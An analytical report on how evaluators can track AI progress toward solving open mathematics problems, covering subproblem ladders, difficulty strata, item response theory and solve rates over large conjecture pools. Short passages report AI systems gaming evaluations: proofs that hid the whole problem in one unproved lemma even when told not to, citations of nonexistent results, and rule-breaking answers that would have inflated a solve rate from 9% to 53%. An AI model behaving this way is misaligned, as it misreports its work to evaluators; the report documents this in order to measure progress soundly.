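Epoch AI added the 668-row Hadamard matrix to its list in February 2026. Call the number of positions where two rows agree, minus the number where they disagree, the balance of the two rows. In a Hadamard matrix, every balance is zero. An evaluator could have built this ladder at the time:

| Rung | What the system has to produce | Status in February 2026 |
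|---|---|---|
| 1 | A Hadamard matrix with 428 rows | Known |
| 2 | A 668-row grid in which every balance is a multiple of 32 | Known since 2001 |
| 3 | The same, with multiples of 64 | Known |
| 4 | The same, with multiples of 128 | Beyond the published record |
| Top | A 668-row grid in which every balance is zero | Open |

Rung 1 uses a smaller parameter, and the others weaken the statement. A balance must lie between −668 and 668, so requiring it to be a multiple of a fixed number leaves 41 possible values on rung 2, 21 on rung 3 and 11 on rung 4. If that number is above 668, the balance can only be zero, and the grid is a true Hadamard matrix. A program can check a proposed solution to any rung in moments.

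A system could pass the first three rungs by recalling a published construction, so only rung 4 would test discovery. We don't know whether any system would have made progress on rung 4 before the full solution arrived in August. A longer ladder, with 668 as a rung on the way to 1132, would have been completed in one weekend. *Smallest unsolved instance of the Hadamard conjecture* lists 668, 716, 892 and 1132 as the only sizes up to 1208 that had no known matrix. Nechita recounts that the August announcement supplied a matrix for every missing size up to 2000.

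### Why the rungs should move first

Suppose a solve takes five steps, and a system completes each one with probability s, whatever happens on the others. Its chance of completing all five is:

full solve rate = s × s × s × s × s = s⁵

| Success on each step | Full solve rate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 33% |

An evaluator who counts only full solves will see the solve rate rise only from 1% to 3% as step success rises from 40% to 50%. By the formula used earlier for comparing two models, detecting that change would take about 720 problems per model. Detecting the rise in step success would take about 385 single-step tests, or 77 problems with five steps each.

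The lead time could also be long. If the success rate on individual steps rose by ten percentage points every six months, an alarm set at 50% would go off 18 months before the system could solve a third of the problems.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Easier subproblems can give early warning only if ability builds up gradually. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described abilities that were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If the ability to solve open problems emerges in this way, models may start solving the easier subproblems and the full problem at about the same time.

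Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had produced many of these jumps. If a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, the score is roughly the per-digit accuracy raised to the fifth power, so it can seem to jump even while per-digit accuracy rises smoothly. When they rescored arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models by how many symbols were wrong, the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one that gave credit only for an exact match and one that gave credit only for picking the right option.

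Wei objected that people often care about the exact answer, since 37 is the wrong answer to 15 + 23. The same goes for a proof. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) raised a more serious difficulty. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their training loss fell below a threshold, even under a continuous score.

Later evidence partly supports both views. Hu and colleagues ran tasks repeatedly and found steady improvement even where scores had been zero. But on one task, success rose faster than the usual formula allows, and they thought a combination of separate internal mechanisms explained this better than a chain of steps. Howe's small models learned to copy quite abruptly, but one internal component changed long beforehand. So an ability can appear suddenly even when something else changes earlier, and evaluators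 have to know in advance what to measure.

That is harder for open problems than for arithmetic. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo needed the correct answer to count the wrong symbols in a model's answer, and nobody has the correct answer to an open problem.

### Linked steps and uneven steps

The s⁵ formula assumes that success on each step is independent of success on the others. If a system either has the key idea and completes all five steps, or lacks it and completes none, then a 40% success rate on each step means a full solve rate of 40%, not the 1% the formula gives. A system that completes each step 80% of the time could also fail every problem, by failing exactly one of the five steps each time. So an evaluator who sees 80% on every step, but doesn't know how the steps are linked, knows only that the full solve rate is between 0% and 80%.

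In practice, success on one step is probably positively correlated with success on the others, because a system that knows a subject well tends to do better on every step. The formula would then underestimate the full solve rate, and an alarm based on it would come late.

Uneven difficulty causes the opposite error. Suppose a system completes four of the five steps 95% of the time and the fifth only 1% of the time. The average success rate per step is 76%, for which the formula gives a full solve rate of 26%. The true rate is 0.8%, and raising success on the four easy steps to 99% would still leave it just under 1%. An evaluator should therefore report the results for each step separately and focus mostly on the hardest one.

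AlphaProof Nexus solved an easier version of a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, but it needed one more step, a candidate counterexample to check, before it could settle the version Green intended. The problem asks whether two families of functions are the same. The system solved it for functions with real values, but Green explained that he had meant complex values, and the system could not immediately settle that version. A numerical search then found a possible counterexample. Tsoukalas and colleagues wrote a new Lean problem asking whether the counterexample worked, and the system proved that it did.

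For many problems the hardest step is working out what to prove. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who writes that finding the statements of crucial lemmas is "often much more difficult than proving them". An evaluator who builds a ladder from the right lemmas has already done that work for the system, so the system might solve every subproblem and still be unable to find the lemmas for the next problem. As with the milestone method, a system may also reach the top of the ladder by a route the evaluator didn't plan for.

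### Why an unfinished Lean proof has no score

The share of lemmas proved is not a reliable score for an unfinished Lean proof, even though a system working in Lean writes its own lemmas as it goes. The gaps are easy to count, since each can be filled with a placeholder called "sorry" that lets the rest of the file compile. But the count doesn't show how much of the proof remains, because a file with no proof at all contains one placeholder, and so does a file that lacks a single routine step.

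Tsoukalas and colleagues describe an agent's attempt at Erdős Problem 125. The problem concerns sums of two numbers, one written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other with only 0 and 1 in base 4. It asks whether the share of whole numbers that are such sums stays above some fixed positive level, however far you count. The agent guessed that it does not and wrote four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three, all about the sizes of the sets of numbers involved. The fourth stated that there is no such positive level, which was the original problem again. Scoring the attempt by the share of lemmas proved would have given it 75%.

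The agent decided that the fourth lemma was "too monolithic" and split it up. One new lemma was that powers of 3 and powers of 4 come very close to each other, and another was that the sums have gaps wherever this happens. For example, 3⁵ = 243 is close to 4⁴ = 256. The largest allowed number below 243 in base 3 is 121, and the largest below 256 in base 4 is 85, so two such numbers add up to at most 206. Any sum that uses a larger number is at least 243, so no sum falls from 207 to 242. AlphaProof proved everything that remained in under three minutes. The new lemmas would have made excellent rungs, but the agent wrote them only when it was nearly finished.

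AlphaProof Nexus uses other AI models' judgments to choose which unfinished proofs to develop further, since partial proofs have "no objective fitness", as Adamczewski puts it. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks up to seven unfinished proofs at a time for plausibility, clarity and novelty. Its instructions distinguish good gaps, which are routine or technical, from bad gaps, where the core insight is missing. The system turns the rankings into Elo ratings, the scale used to rate chess players. A proof with a 400-point lead over another has odds of about ten to one of being ranked above it.

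The raters may have helped the search. The full system, which combined them with AlphaProof, was two to five times cheaper than simpler versions on two Erdős problems, but only about half as cost-efficient on most of the others it had solved. The ratings are clearly flawed as a measure of progress. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated proofs for a sample of problems the system had failed to solve, they often found the whole difficulty left in one unproved lemma that restated the problem. The system did this even when told not to. Other highly rated proofs relied on "established results" that did not exist.

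The ratings are also relative. A rating of 1500 means a proof did well against the others in its collection, which may all be hopeless. If a newer model's proofs were all better, their average rating might not change.

An evaluator can avoid these problems by stating the lemmas in Lean before the test and having each system prove them. Lean can then check every proof, and the results are comparable between systems. This works only if the evaluator's lemmas are worth proving.

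### How to tell whether a rung predicts the top

Successes on easier cases have been poor guides to when harder ones would be solved. Mathematicians had a Hadamard matrix for every smaller possible size by 2005, but the 668-row case took another 21 years. The polynomial for M23 came more than 35 years after the polynomials for the rest of its family. Those were human efforts, and AI systems might progress more steadily from easier to harder cases, but that isn't a safe assumption.

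A proper test would need many ladders, fixed and published before anyone solves the problems at the top. The evaluator could then rank the problems by how far one model climbed each ladder, and check whether later models solve the higher-ranked problems sooner. Comparing scores across models would not be enough, because newer models do better on almost everything, so rung scores and full solves will tend to rise together even if the rungs are unrelated to the problems at the top. The evaluator should also count the ladders that a model climbed without a solve following, since those are false alarms.

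This would take many problems. If later models solve 30% of the problems with high rung scores and 10% of the rest within a year, researchers would need about 60 ladders in each group, or 120 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Epoch AI's list had only 50 problems in July.

Recently solved problems allow a quicker check. Once a proof is public, an evaluator knows which lemmas it used and can test models whose training data ends before the proof appeared. If a lemma is a step toward the solution, giving it to the model should raise the full solve rate. With five independent steps at 60% each, supplying one would raise the rate from 8% to 13%. In the uneven example, supplying the hard step would raise it from 0.8% to 81%. Problem 125 would be a good first test because its proof consists of lemmas in Lean. This kind of test can show that a lemma mattered for that proof,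 but not that an evaluator could have identified it beforehand.

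## Problem sets graded by difficulty

Experts have to build a separate ladder for each open problem. An evaluator can instead collect many unrelated problems and sort them into strata, groups of roughly similar difficulty. If the problems range widely enough in difficulty, the best current model will always solve problems in some stratum part of the time. The solve rate on that stratum can rise visibly while the rate on the hardest stratum is still zero.

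### How strata restore a trend

Item response theory, which test designers developed for human exams, describes this with one equation. An item is a single question, here a single problem. The chance that a model solves it is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the problem's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, P is 50%. The problem's discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. If a is 1, a model solves a problem 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the problem's difficulty, and 95% of the time when it is three units above.

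Suppose an evaluator has four strata with difficulties of 0, 3, 6 and 9, all with a = 1. The best model's ability starts at 0 and rises by three units a year.

| Time | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 3 | Difficulty 6 | Difficulty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 1 year | 95% | 50% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2 years | 99.8% | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 3 years | 99.99% | 99.8% | 95% | 50% |

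With 50 problems per stratum, the hardest stratum would yield on average about 0.1 solves after one year, two after two years and 25 after three. An evaluator who tracked only that stratum would get little warning, but results from all four would show after one year that ability had risen by three units. The evaluator could then forecast a 50% chance of solving each of the hardest problems two years later.

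That forecast requires knowing that the hardest stratum has a difficulty of 9, and failures alone can't establish this. If a model fails all 50 problems, its true solve rate could still be as high as about 6%, so the stratum lies at least 2.8 units above the model's ability. If ability rises three units a year, the model is at least 11 months away from an even chance of solving one of these problems, but it could be decades away. The evaluator needs some other way to judge how hard the unsolved problems are.

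### Why a solve rate near 50% is the most informative

The same equation shows how much one attempt adds to an estimate of the model's ability. Let x be 1 for a solve and 0 for a failure. The logarithm of the probability of the result is:

x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)

As θ rises, P rises at the rate aP(1 − P). The logarithm therefore changes at the rate a(1 − P) if the result was a solve, and −aP if it was a failure. Statisticians square this rate, average it over the two outcomes and call the answer the information in the item:

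information = P × a²(1 − P)² + (1 − P) × a²P² = a²P(1 − P)

The total information from independent problems is the sum of the information from each, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of that total.

The information peaks at 0.25a² when P is 50%. It is still 0.16a² at 20% or 80%, but only 0.0099a² at 1%, about one twenty-fifth of the peak. (The earlier calculation in bits gave about one twelfth, because it measured how surprising a result is and not how precisely it locates a model's ability.)

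If GPT-6 Astra had a 3% chance of solving each problem in FrontierMath Erdős, all 68 together would provide as much information as eight problems it had a 50% chance of solving. The actual results provide less, because Astra solved two of the problems every time and most of them never. An evaluator with a limited budget should spend most of it on strata whose problems the current model solves about 20% to 80% of the time, and a smaller part on the next harder stratum.

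### The same models on easier and harder sets

Existing tests can provide rough difficulty levels. FrontierMath's original problems have known answers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to problems for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level. Digital Applied (2026) describes each Tier 4 problem as the product of several weeks' research by a professor or postdoc. OEIS Open Lite consists of 100 number-sequence conjectures chosen at random from OEIS Open.

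Two more sets consist mainly of open problems. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, which has ten solved problems and 103 open ones whose answers a program can check. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) presents qtBench. Most of its 29 open problems are to find a simple rule that exactly explains a pattern in a family of polynomials.

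| Set | Problems | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 285 | 87% | – | – |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 41 | 88% | – | – |
| HorizonMath, solved problems | 10 | – | 70% | – |
| OEIS Open Lite | 100 | 44% | 43% | – |
| HorizonMath, open problems | 103 | – | 6% | – |
| qtBench | 29 | – | – | 0% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 0% | 0% | 3% |

(Dashes mark scores left out of this comparison. Budgets and software differ between sets, so the rates do not depend on difficulty alone.)

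Claude Fable 5 might seem to have mastered research mathematics or to have no chance at it, depending on whether a reader saw only its Tier 4 score or only its Erdős score. OEIS Open Lite is the best of these sets for comparing Claude Fable 5 with a slightly stronger model, because each problem gives nearly as much information as a problem can.

#### Saturation and corrections

Until recently, Tier 4 was in the useful range. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of it, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 31%, as The Decoder reported, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a score of 88% for Claude Fable 5, which leaves only five of the 41 private problems unsolved. No model can now beat Fable 5 significantly on Tier 4 alone, because McNemar's test would require at least six new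 solves, even if the model lost none.

Part of the rise came from repairs to the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. For Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores rose across the board while rankings stayed broadly similar, as backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports.

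The effect on the trend could be large. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% by solving 15 of 48 problems. If 38% of those problems were flawed and no model could score on them, only about 30 were sound, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved half of the sound problems. On the ability scale, with a = 1, going from 31% to 88% is a gain of 2.8 units, while going from 50% to 88% is a gain of 2.0. More than a quarter of the apparent progress would be due to the corrections. If models could sometimes score on flawed problems, the share would be smaller. The safest remedy is to rerun the older models on the corrected problems, which Epoch AI has done for some of those models.

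#### Does one scale fit every set?

If a single ability determined every score, a lead on one set would predict a lead on the others. GPT-5.5 solved about 75% of Tier 4, which puts it 0.9 units behind Claude Fable 5. If both sets had the same discrimination, GPT-5.5 should solve about 24% of OEIS Open Lite. But Adamczewski found that the two newest models led the previous generation, which included GPT-5.5, by only a few percentage points on that set.

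One explanation is that OEIS Open Lite separates stronger models from weaker ones less sharply. Another is that it tests something different, since it requires Lean proofs while FrontierMath's original problems require only an answer.

On broader indexes, too, the ranking of models depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on a general capabilities index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Astra also set the record on the mathematics version of the index, but Fable 5.1 leads the software engineering version by 167 to 164. An evaluator should therefore fit separate abilities for different kinds of work, and check that strata meant to form one scale rank the models consistently.

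### HorizonMath's four levels

HorizonMath grades its problems by difficulty. Level 0 contains the ten problems that people have already solved. Wang and colleagues sorted the open problems into the other levels by judgement. Level 1 problems are probably solvable with known techniques or near-term capabilities, level 2 problems need significant new insights, and a solution at level 3 would be a major breakthrough. Wang and colleagues warn that the levels are not objective and are only a guide.

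GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting solved seven problems at level 0, three at level 1, three at level 2 and none at level 3. GPT-5.4 Pro solved five at level 0 and the same three at level 1, but none at higher levels. Difficulty levels should produce this pattern, with the stronger model solving harder problems. Six of the nine systems tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved no open problems, so only their level 0 scores, which ranged from one to three, could separate them. Ten problems are too few to separate systems well. Even the gap between seven solves and one is barely significant, assuming that the stronger model solved everything the weaker one did.

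The counts are also too small to confirm that level 2 is harder than level 1. An earlier version of HorizonMath had 23 problems at level 1 and 60 at level 2. If the proportions are still similar, Sol solved roughly 12% of the level 1 problems and 4% of the level 2 problems. If the two levels were equally hard, at least three of the six solves would fall in level 1 by chance about one time in five.

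Wang and colleagues also measured how often three models with visible reasoning switched strategy. The rate rose with every level for all three, and for GLM 5.1 it went from about 1.0 switches per 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at level 0 to 3.0 at level 3. This is some further evidence that the levels reflect something that affects the models' behaviour, even where they solve nothing, though it may be the problems' fame rather than their difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 used about 102,000 tokens on an average failed attempt at level 0 and only 74,000 at level 3. It may have stopped sooner on problems it recognized as hopeless, so a score of zero at the top level may partly reflect a lack of effort.

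Hard strata also lead models to cheat. In one setup, GPT-5.6 Sol produced ten valid solves and 50 answers that matched the required number but broke the rules, for example by using forbidden numerical methods. Without the program that screens out such answers, its solve rate would have been 53% instead of 9%.

### How people judge difficulty without a solution

Nobody can measure the difficulty of an unsolved problem directly, so evaluators rely on signs that people have tried and failed to solve it. The mathematician Dan Romik, in Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, calls a problem's open status a "strong, honest signal" of difficulty, though this is true only if people have worked on the problem.

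Thomas Bloom objected to using his own website as a benchmark because the Erdős problems differ hugely in difficulty, importance and the effort mathematicians have put into them. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and had been forgotten until the website popularized them. The solutions to these problems were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Bloom makes an exception for three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture, which had been the subject of numerous papers and partial results. A count that treats all these solves alike combines easy and hard problems, and it can rise because people gave AI systems more of the easy ones.

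Bloom chose the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős to try to identify the top tier in advance. He set no target number and no upper limit on difficulty. Where Erdős's wording allowed several questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured the spirit of the problem, usually the hardest. He expects most solutions to contain important new ideas.

The set has no upper limit on difficulty, so it probably covers a wide range. Its solve rate may therefore rise slowly over many years, rather than steeply as it would for problems of similar difficulty. Dividing the 68 problems into two or three difficulty groups before testing would have made the trend easier to read, if Bloom could have ranked them reliably.

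Bloom's list does not closely follow Erdős's cash prizes, which Erdős set according to his own view of a problem's importance or difficulty. The list includes many problems with large prizes and many with none, and it leaves out some open problems with large prizes.

Age and past effort are easier to check. A problem can enter the lowest of the four tiers in FrontierMath: Open Problems only if it is at least ten years old and at least two independent teams have worked on it. But the tiers rank problems by how notable a solution would be. Epoch AI defines the top tier, "Breakthrough", by whether the typical mathematician would want to know about the result. An important problem can be easier than an obscure one, so evaluators should not treat these tiers as a difficulty scale.

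For OEIS Open, Adamczewski measured attention by counting references to each sequence. For 47% of the conjectures, the sequence's database entry listed no links or references. A reference is also weak evidence of effort, because someone can cite a sequence without looking at the conjecture about it.

### When problems hard for people are easy for machines

Even a perfect ranking of how hard problems are for people might not match how hard they are for AI. Claude Fable 5 did about equally well on FrontierMath's research-level Tier 4 and on the three tiers below it. Earlier in the year, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 12 points lower on Tier 4 than on the other three. Tier 4 has only 41 problems, so Fable 5's true success rate there could be anywhere from 74% to 96%. The tier may still be somewhat harder for it, but the large gap that the designers presumably intended is gone.

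A problem's age has also been a poor guide to its difficulty. Astra disproved Problem 1, which had been open since 1931, but failed on dozens of newer problems on the same list. Proving one of the OEIS conjectures from 2003 with a Claude model cost $33, while proving one from 2025 cost $86.

Bloom's remarks in the editorial commentary suggest a reason. Mathematicians specialize so heavily that they leave gaps between fields, and AI has been good at filling these gaps by combining existing ideas. The unit distance counterexample, for instance, applied deep results from number theory to a problem about points in the plane. Specialists in both fields can fail to solve a problem like that for decades, even when a system trained on both literatures could solve it.

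The format of a test can also make problems harder for machines. The unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. According to Epoch AI, a later version in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked one deep result that the paper could cite. Under a $300 budget, that problem might belong in a much higher stratum if the proof had to be written in Lean than if human referees checked it.

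Experts have also misjudged which problems AI would solve next. Cainelli and colleagues chose problems that they thought no public model could solve, and GPT-6 Astra solved none of them in two hours each. They did not expect much from OpenAI's internal models either, but those models proposed solutions to 21 problems, and Cainelli and colleagues consider ten of the solutions genuine. The internal runs used OpenAI's own software, so the difference is not due to the models alone. Still, this difficulty level was close to ideal for testing OpenAI's internal system, though uninformative for GPT-6 Astra.

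In mid-2026, Romik expected the next year's AI breakthroughs to be fairly short proofs, mostly counterexamples or rare objects. OpenAI's 199-page proof of a theorem on the zeta function appeared in October, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November.

Evaluators can grade problems without relying on experts by checking which earlier models solved them. This works for the lower levels, but it can't rank the problems at the top, because no model has solved any of them.

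Evaluators may also be tempted to regrade problems after they are solved. Bloom says he may lower his estimate of a problem's difficulty if its solution turns out to be simple, which is reasonable for a mathematician. But if an evaluator moves every solved problem to an easier stratum, the solve rate in the hardest stratum will stay at 0% however capable the models become. Evaluators therefore have to measure the trend using the difficulty labels assigned before testing.

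### Problems that no system can solve

An unsolvable problem gives no information about ability. Its P is zero for every value of θ, so P(1 − P) is zero as well.

Unsolvable problems mainly affect sets that require solvers to find a mathematical object. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems are unsolvable, based on very rough guesses about each one. It left out problems that mathematicians agree have no solution, but kept those with no consensus. One of the problems it kept amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a major open question about the shape of four-dimensional spaces. If the conjecture is true, no system can solve that problem.

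HorizonMath has a similar case at level 1, its easiest level of open problems, which Wang and colleagues consider likely to be solvable. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10 × 10 grid in which each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces every ordered pair of symbols exactly once. The problem asks for three squares that are all orthogonal to one another, and nobody knows whether they exist. If they don't, nobody can produce them, and the problem is harder than anything at level 3.

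Epoch AI's estimate means that between five and 20 of the 50 problems are impossible, so the highest achievable solve rate is between 60% and 90%. A model that solved half of the solvable problems would score between 30% and 45%. A model stuck at 70% might have solved every solvable problem, so, as Daniel Litt says in the editorial commentary, "we'll never know when the benchmark is saturated".

Unsolvable problems affect comparisons between models less, because a new model that solves twice as many of the solvable problems as an old one also gets twice the overall score. But the evaluator pays for 50 problems and gets a test only as precise as one with 30 to 45.

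FrontierMath Erdős mostly avoids this because it accepts disproofs. The remaining risk is that a conjecture is independent of Lean's basic axioms, in which case neither a proof nor a disproof exists.

When someone proves that a problem on Epoch AI's list is unsolvable, Epoch AI will mark it as solved by AI if the proof is mainly AI's work, and remove it if the proof is mainly human work. Suppose a model has solved five of 50 problems and mathematicians then show that ten of the others are impossible. With those ten removed, the model's solve rate rises from 10% to 12.5%, although the model has not changed. To keep scores comparable over time, an evaluator would have to remove the same ten problems from every earlier model's score.

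## Solve rates over large pools of conjectures

Grading open problems by difficulty takes expert judgement, which is often wrong. An evaluator can rely less on that judgement by having a system attempt a pool of hundreds or thousands of open problems under one protocol and reporting the share it solves. Most attempts fail, but a large enough pool can yield dozens of solves instead of one or two.

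### Why a pool makes the rate measurable

Dividing the standard error of a solve rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), by the rate p gives the error as a share of the rate itself. When p is small, this is roughly:

relative error ≈ 1 / √(number of solves)

Precision therefore depends almost entirely on the number of solves. With two solves, the error is about 71% of the rate. It falls to 15% with 44 solves and 5% with 400.

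The conjectures in OEIS Open come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public database whose contributors often add conjectures about the sequences they record. Tsoukalas and colleagues started with 2,649 open conjectures. They used Google's Gemini model to pick 500 that looked interesting, were not famous and seemed suitable for automated proof, and to translate them into Lean. Eight dropped out for technical reasons, and AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 of the remaining 492, or 9%. Adamczewski later gave the same 492 to general-purpose models with a few simple tools and a limit of $50 per conjecture, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147, or 30%.

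The standard error is √(0.299 × 0.701 / 492), or 2.1 percentage points, for 147 out of 492, and 1.3 points for 44 out of 492. The 21-point gap is more than eight times the standard error of the difference, so luck can't explain it. The Gemini model inside AlphaProof Nexus came out in February 2026, about three months before Opus 4.8.

Part of the gap may have other causes. The two systems used different software around the model. Tsoukalas and colleagues counted only conjectures that passed a manual review, while Adamczewski did not recheck the Lean statements and thinks some are probably faulty. Even if a third of Opus's solves did not count, its rate would be 20%, still more than twice that of AlphaProof Nexus.

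Separating the best models is harder. GPT-5.5 solved 26% of the conjectures and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. Opus's lead over Gemini is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, which is convincing. Its lead over GPT-5.5 is only about 1.4 times the standard error, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 18% of the time. A paired test might settle whether Opus is better than GPT-5.5, since both models tried the same conjectures. Opus solved about 19 more, which would be significant under McNemar's test if the two models had more than roughly 90 solves in common. Adamczewski has published the individual results, so anyone can check the overlap.

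On OEIS Open Lite, with a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 solved 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43%. Each score has a standard error of five points, so the two models are effectively tied. Adamczewski projects that the best models would solve about 216 of the full set of 492 at this budget, but anything from about 170 to 265 is plausible given the uncertainty in the smaller sample.

Disputes over individual solves matter less in a large pool. When Adamczewski rechecked Opus's submissions with a different program, the total fell only from 147 to 144, with five solves lost and two gained. With 492 problems per model, an evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the solve rate from 30% to a little over 38%, whereas an evaluator using FrontierMath Erdős would usually miss a doubling of the rate.

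### Why rates from different pools are not comparable

Developers have run three other large sweeps. AlphaProof Nexus attempted all 353 Erdős statements that contributors to *Formal Conjectures* had written in Lean at the time, and solved nine. In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team gave Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, the 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports 13 meaningful correct answers. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 problems. It said its repository would include statistics on the number of problems attempted, which Leech and colleagues give as 4,000.

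| Sweep | Problems | Results | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, Erdős problems | 700 | 13 | 1.9% | 1.1% to 3.2% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős statements | 353 | 9 | 2.5% | 1.3% to 4.8% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, integer sequences | 492 | 44 | 8.9% | 6.7% to 11.8% |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | 372 | 9.3% | 8.4% to 10.2% |
| OEIS Open, Claude Opus 4.8, $50 limit | 492 | 147 | 29.9% | 26.0% to 34.1% |
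| OEIS Open Lite, Claude Fable 5, $200 limit | 100 | 44 | 44% | 34.7% to 53.8% |

The intervals account only for chance, not for differences between the problems. They make OpenAI's internal model look about as strong as AlphaProof Nexus and much weaker than Claude Opus 4.8, even though OpenAI's results include the 7/8 theorem on the zeta function and most of Opus 4.8's results are about obscure sequences.

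The problems differ in difficulty because they were chosen in different ways. Gemini picked the integer-sequence conjectures partly because they seemed suitable for automated proof. The 353 Erdős statements were the ones that contributors had found time to write in Lean, and nobody selected them for interest or difficulty. Leech and colleagues describe OpenAI's 4,000 as major open problems.

Budgets differed too, and solve rates rise with spending. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that OpenAI's average result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. They add that, according to OpenAI, the zeta function theorem did not come from the standard procedure, so even the 372 results were not all produced the same way.

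#### What counts as a result

Aletheia's sweep shows how much a solve rate depends on the definition of success. Aletheia's own verifier passed 212 of the 700 answers. Human graders could judge 200 of those, and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct.

| What the count includes | Results | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 9% |
| Those that addressed the intended problem | 13 | 1.9% |
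| Those with no solution found in the literature | 5 | 0.7% |
| Those that solved the whole problem | 2 | 0.3% |

A strict count of solves would be two. Feng and colleagues judge that none of the five new results would merit a research paper by itself. The team did not have enough experts to check the 488 answers that the verifier had rejected, so the true number of correct answers might be higher than 63.

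The literature search was the longest part of the work. The count of new results fell from nine to five as the team and outside experts found earlier solutions. This happens because, as Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), "open" on Bloom's website means roughly that at least one mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find it.

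The other counts depend just as much on the counting rules. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine Erdős statements that AlphaProof Nexus solved belong to seven problems, four of which it unambiguously resolved. In OpenAI's release, the rate falls from 9.3% to 5.9% if only full solutions count, and to 3.9% if only results with a complete Lean proof count.

In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmark scores and claims to have solved open research problems are different achievements, not levels on a single scale of capability. They recommend recording the exact statement, the tools, the resources and any human help with each result.

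#### Faulty statements

Faulty statements are much more common among the solves than in the pool, because a fault often makes a problem easy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 Lean statements are faulty, and a system solves 60% of those but only 2% of the sound ones. It will solve 30 faulty statements and 19 sound ones, so most of its apparent discoveries will come from faulty statements. The same problem occurred with Aletheia, which worked in ordinary language rather than Lean. Of its 63 technically correct answers, 50 addressed a flawed or misread version of the problem.

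*Formal Conjectures* traces such faults to three causes. The person writing the Lean code may mistranslate a clear statement, the original statement may leave out a condition that mathematicians take for granted, or the original statement may be wrong. Aletheia solved Problem 75 exactly as Erdős had stated it in one of his papers, and experts then concluded that he had misstated it.

Reviewing every solve removes most of these errors from the count. Tsoukalas and colleagues did this and found that the word "density" in two of the Erdős problems could mean several things. After they corrected the statements, AlphaProof Nexus solved the new versions too. *h1* (2026) reports that a theorem prover called h1 proved eight open statements from *Formal Conjectures*, two of them only after someone had corrected the wording. But a fault in the statement can also make a problem harder, and evaluators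 rarely investigate failures.

### How a live list can hide progress

The maintainers of many open-problem collections remove each problem once someone solves it. The solve rate on such a collection can therefore fall even as AI systems improve.

Suppose a pool has 200 easy problems and 800 hard ones. Model A solves 50% of the easy problems and 1% of the hard ones. Model B is stronger and solves 80% of the easy problems and 3% of the hard ones, including everything A solved.

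| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by A | 100 | 8 | 108 of 1,000 (10.8%) |
| Solved by B | 160 | 24 | 184 of 1,000 (18.4%) |
| Solved by B after A's solves leave the list | 60 | 16 | 76 of 892 (8.5%) |

The solve rate rises from 10.8% for Model A to 18.4% for Model B on a frozen set, where solved problems stay in, but falls from 10.8% to 8.5% on the live list. Model A solved half the easy problems and almost none of the hard ones, so removing the solved problems cut the easy share of the live list from 20% to 11% before B started. For the live rate to stay at 10.8%, B would have to solve about 204 of the original 1,000 problems, nearly twice as many as A.

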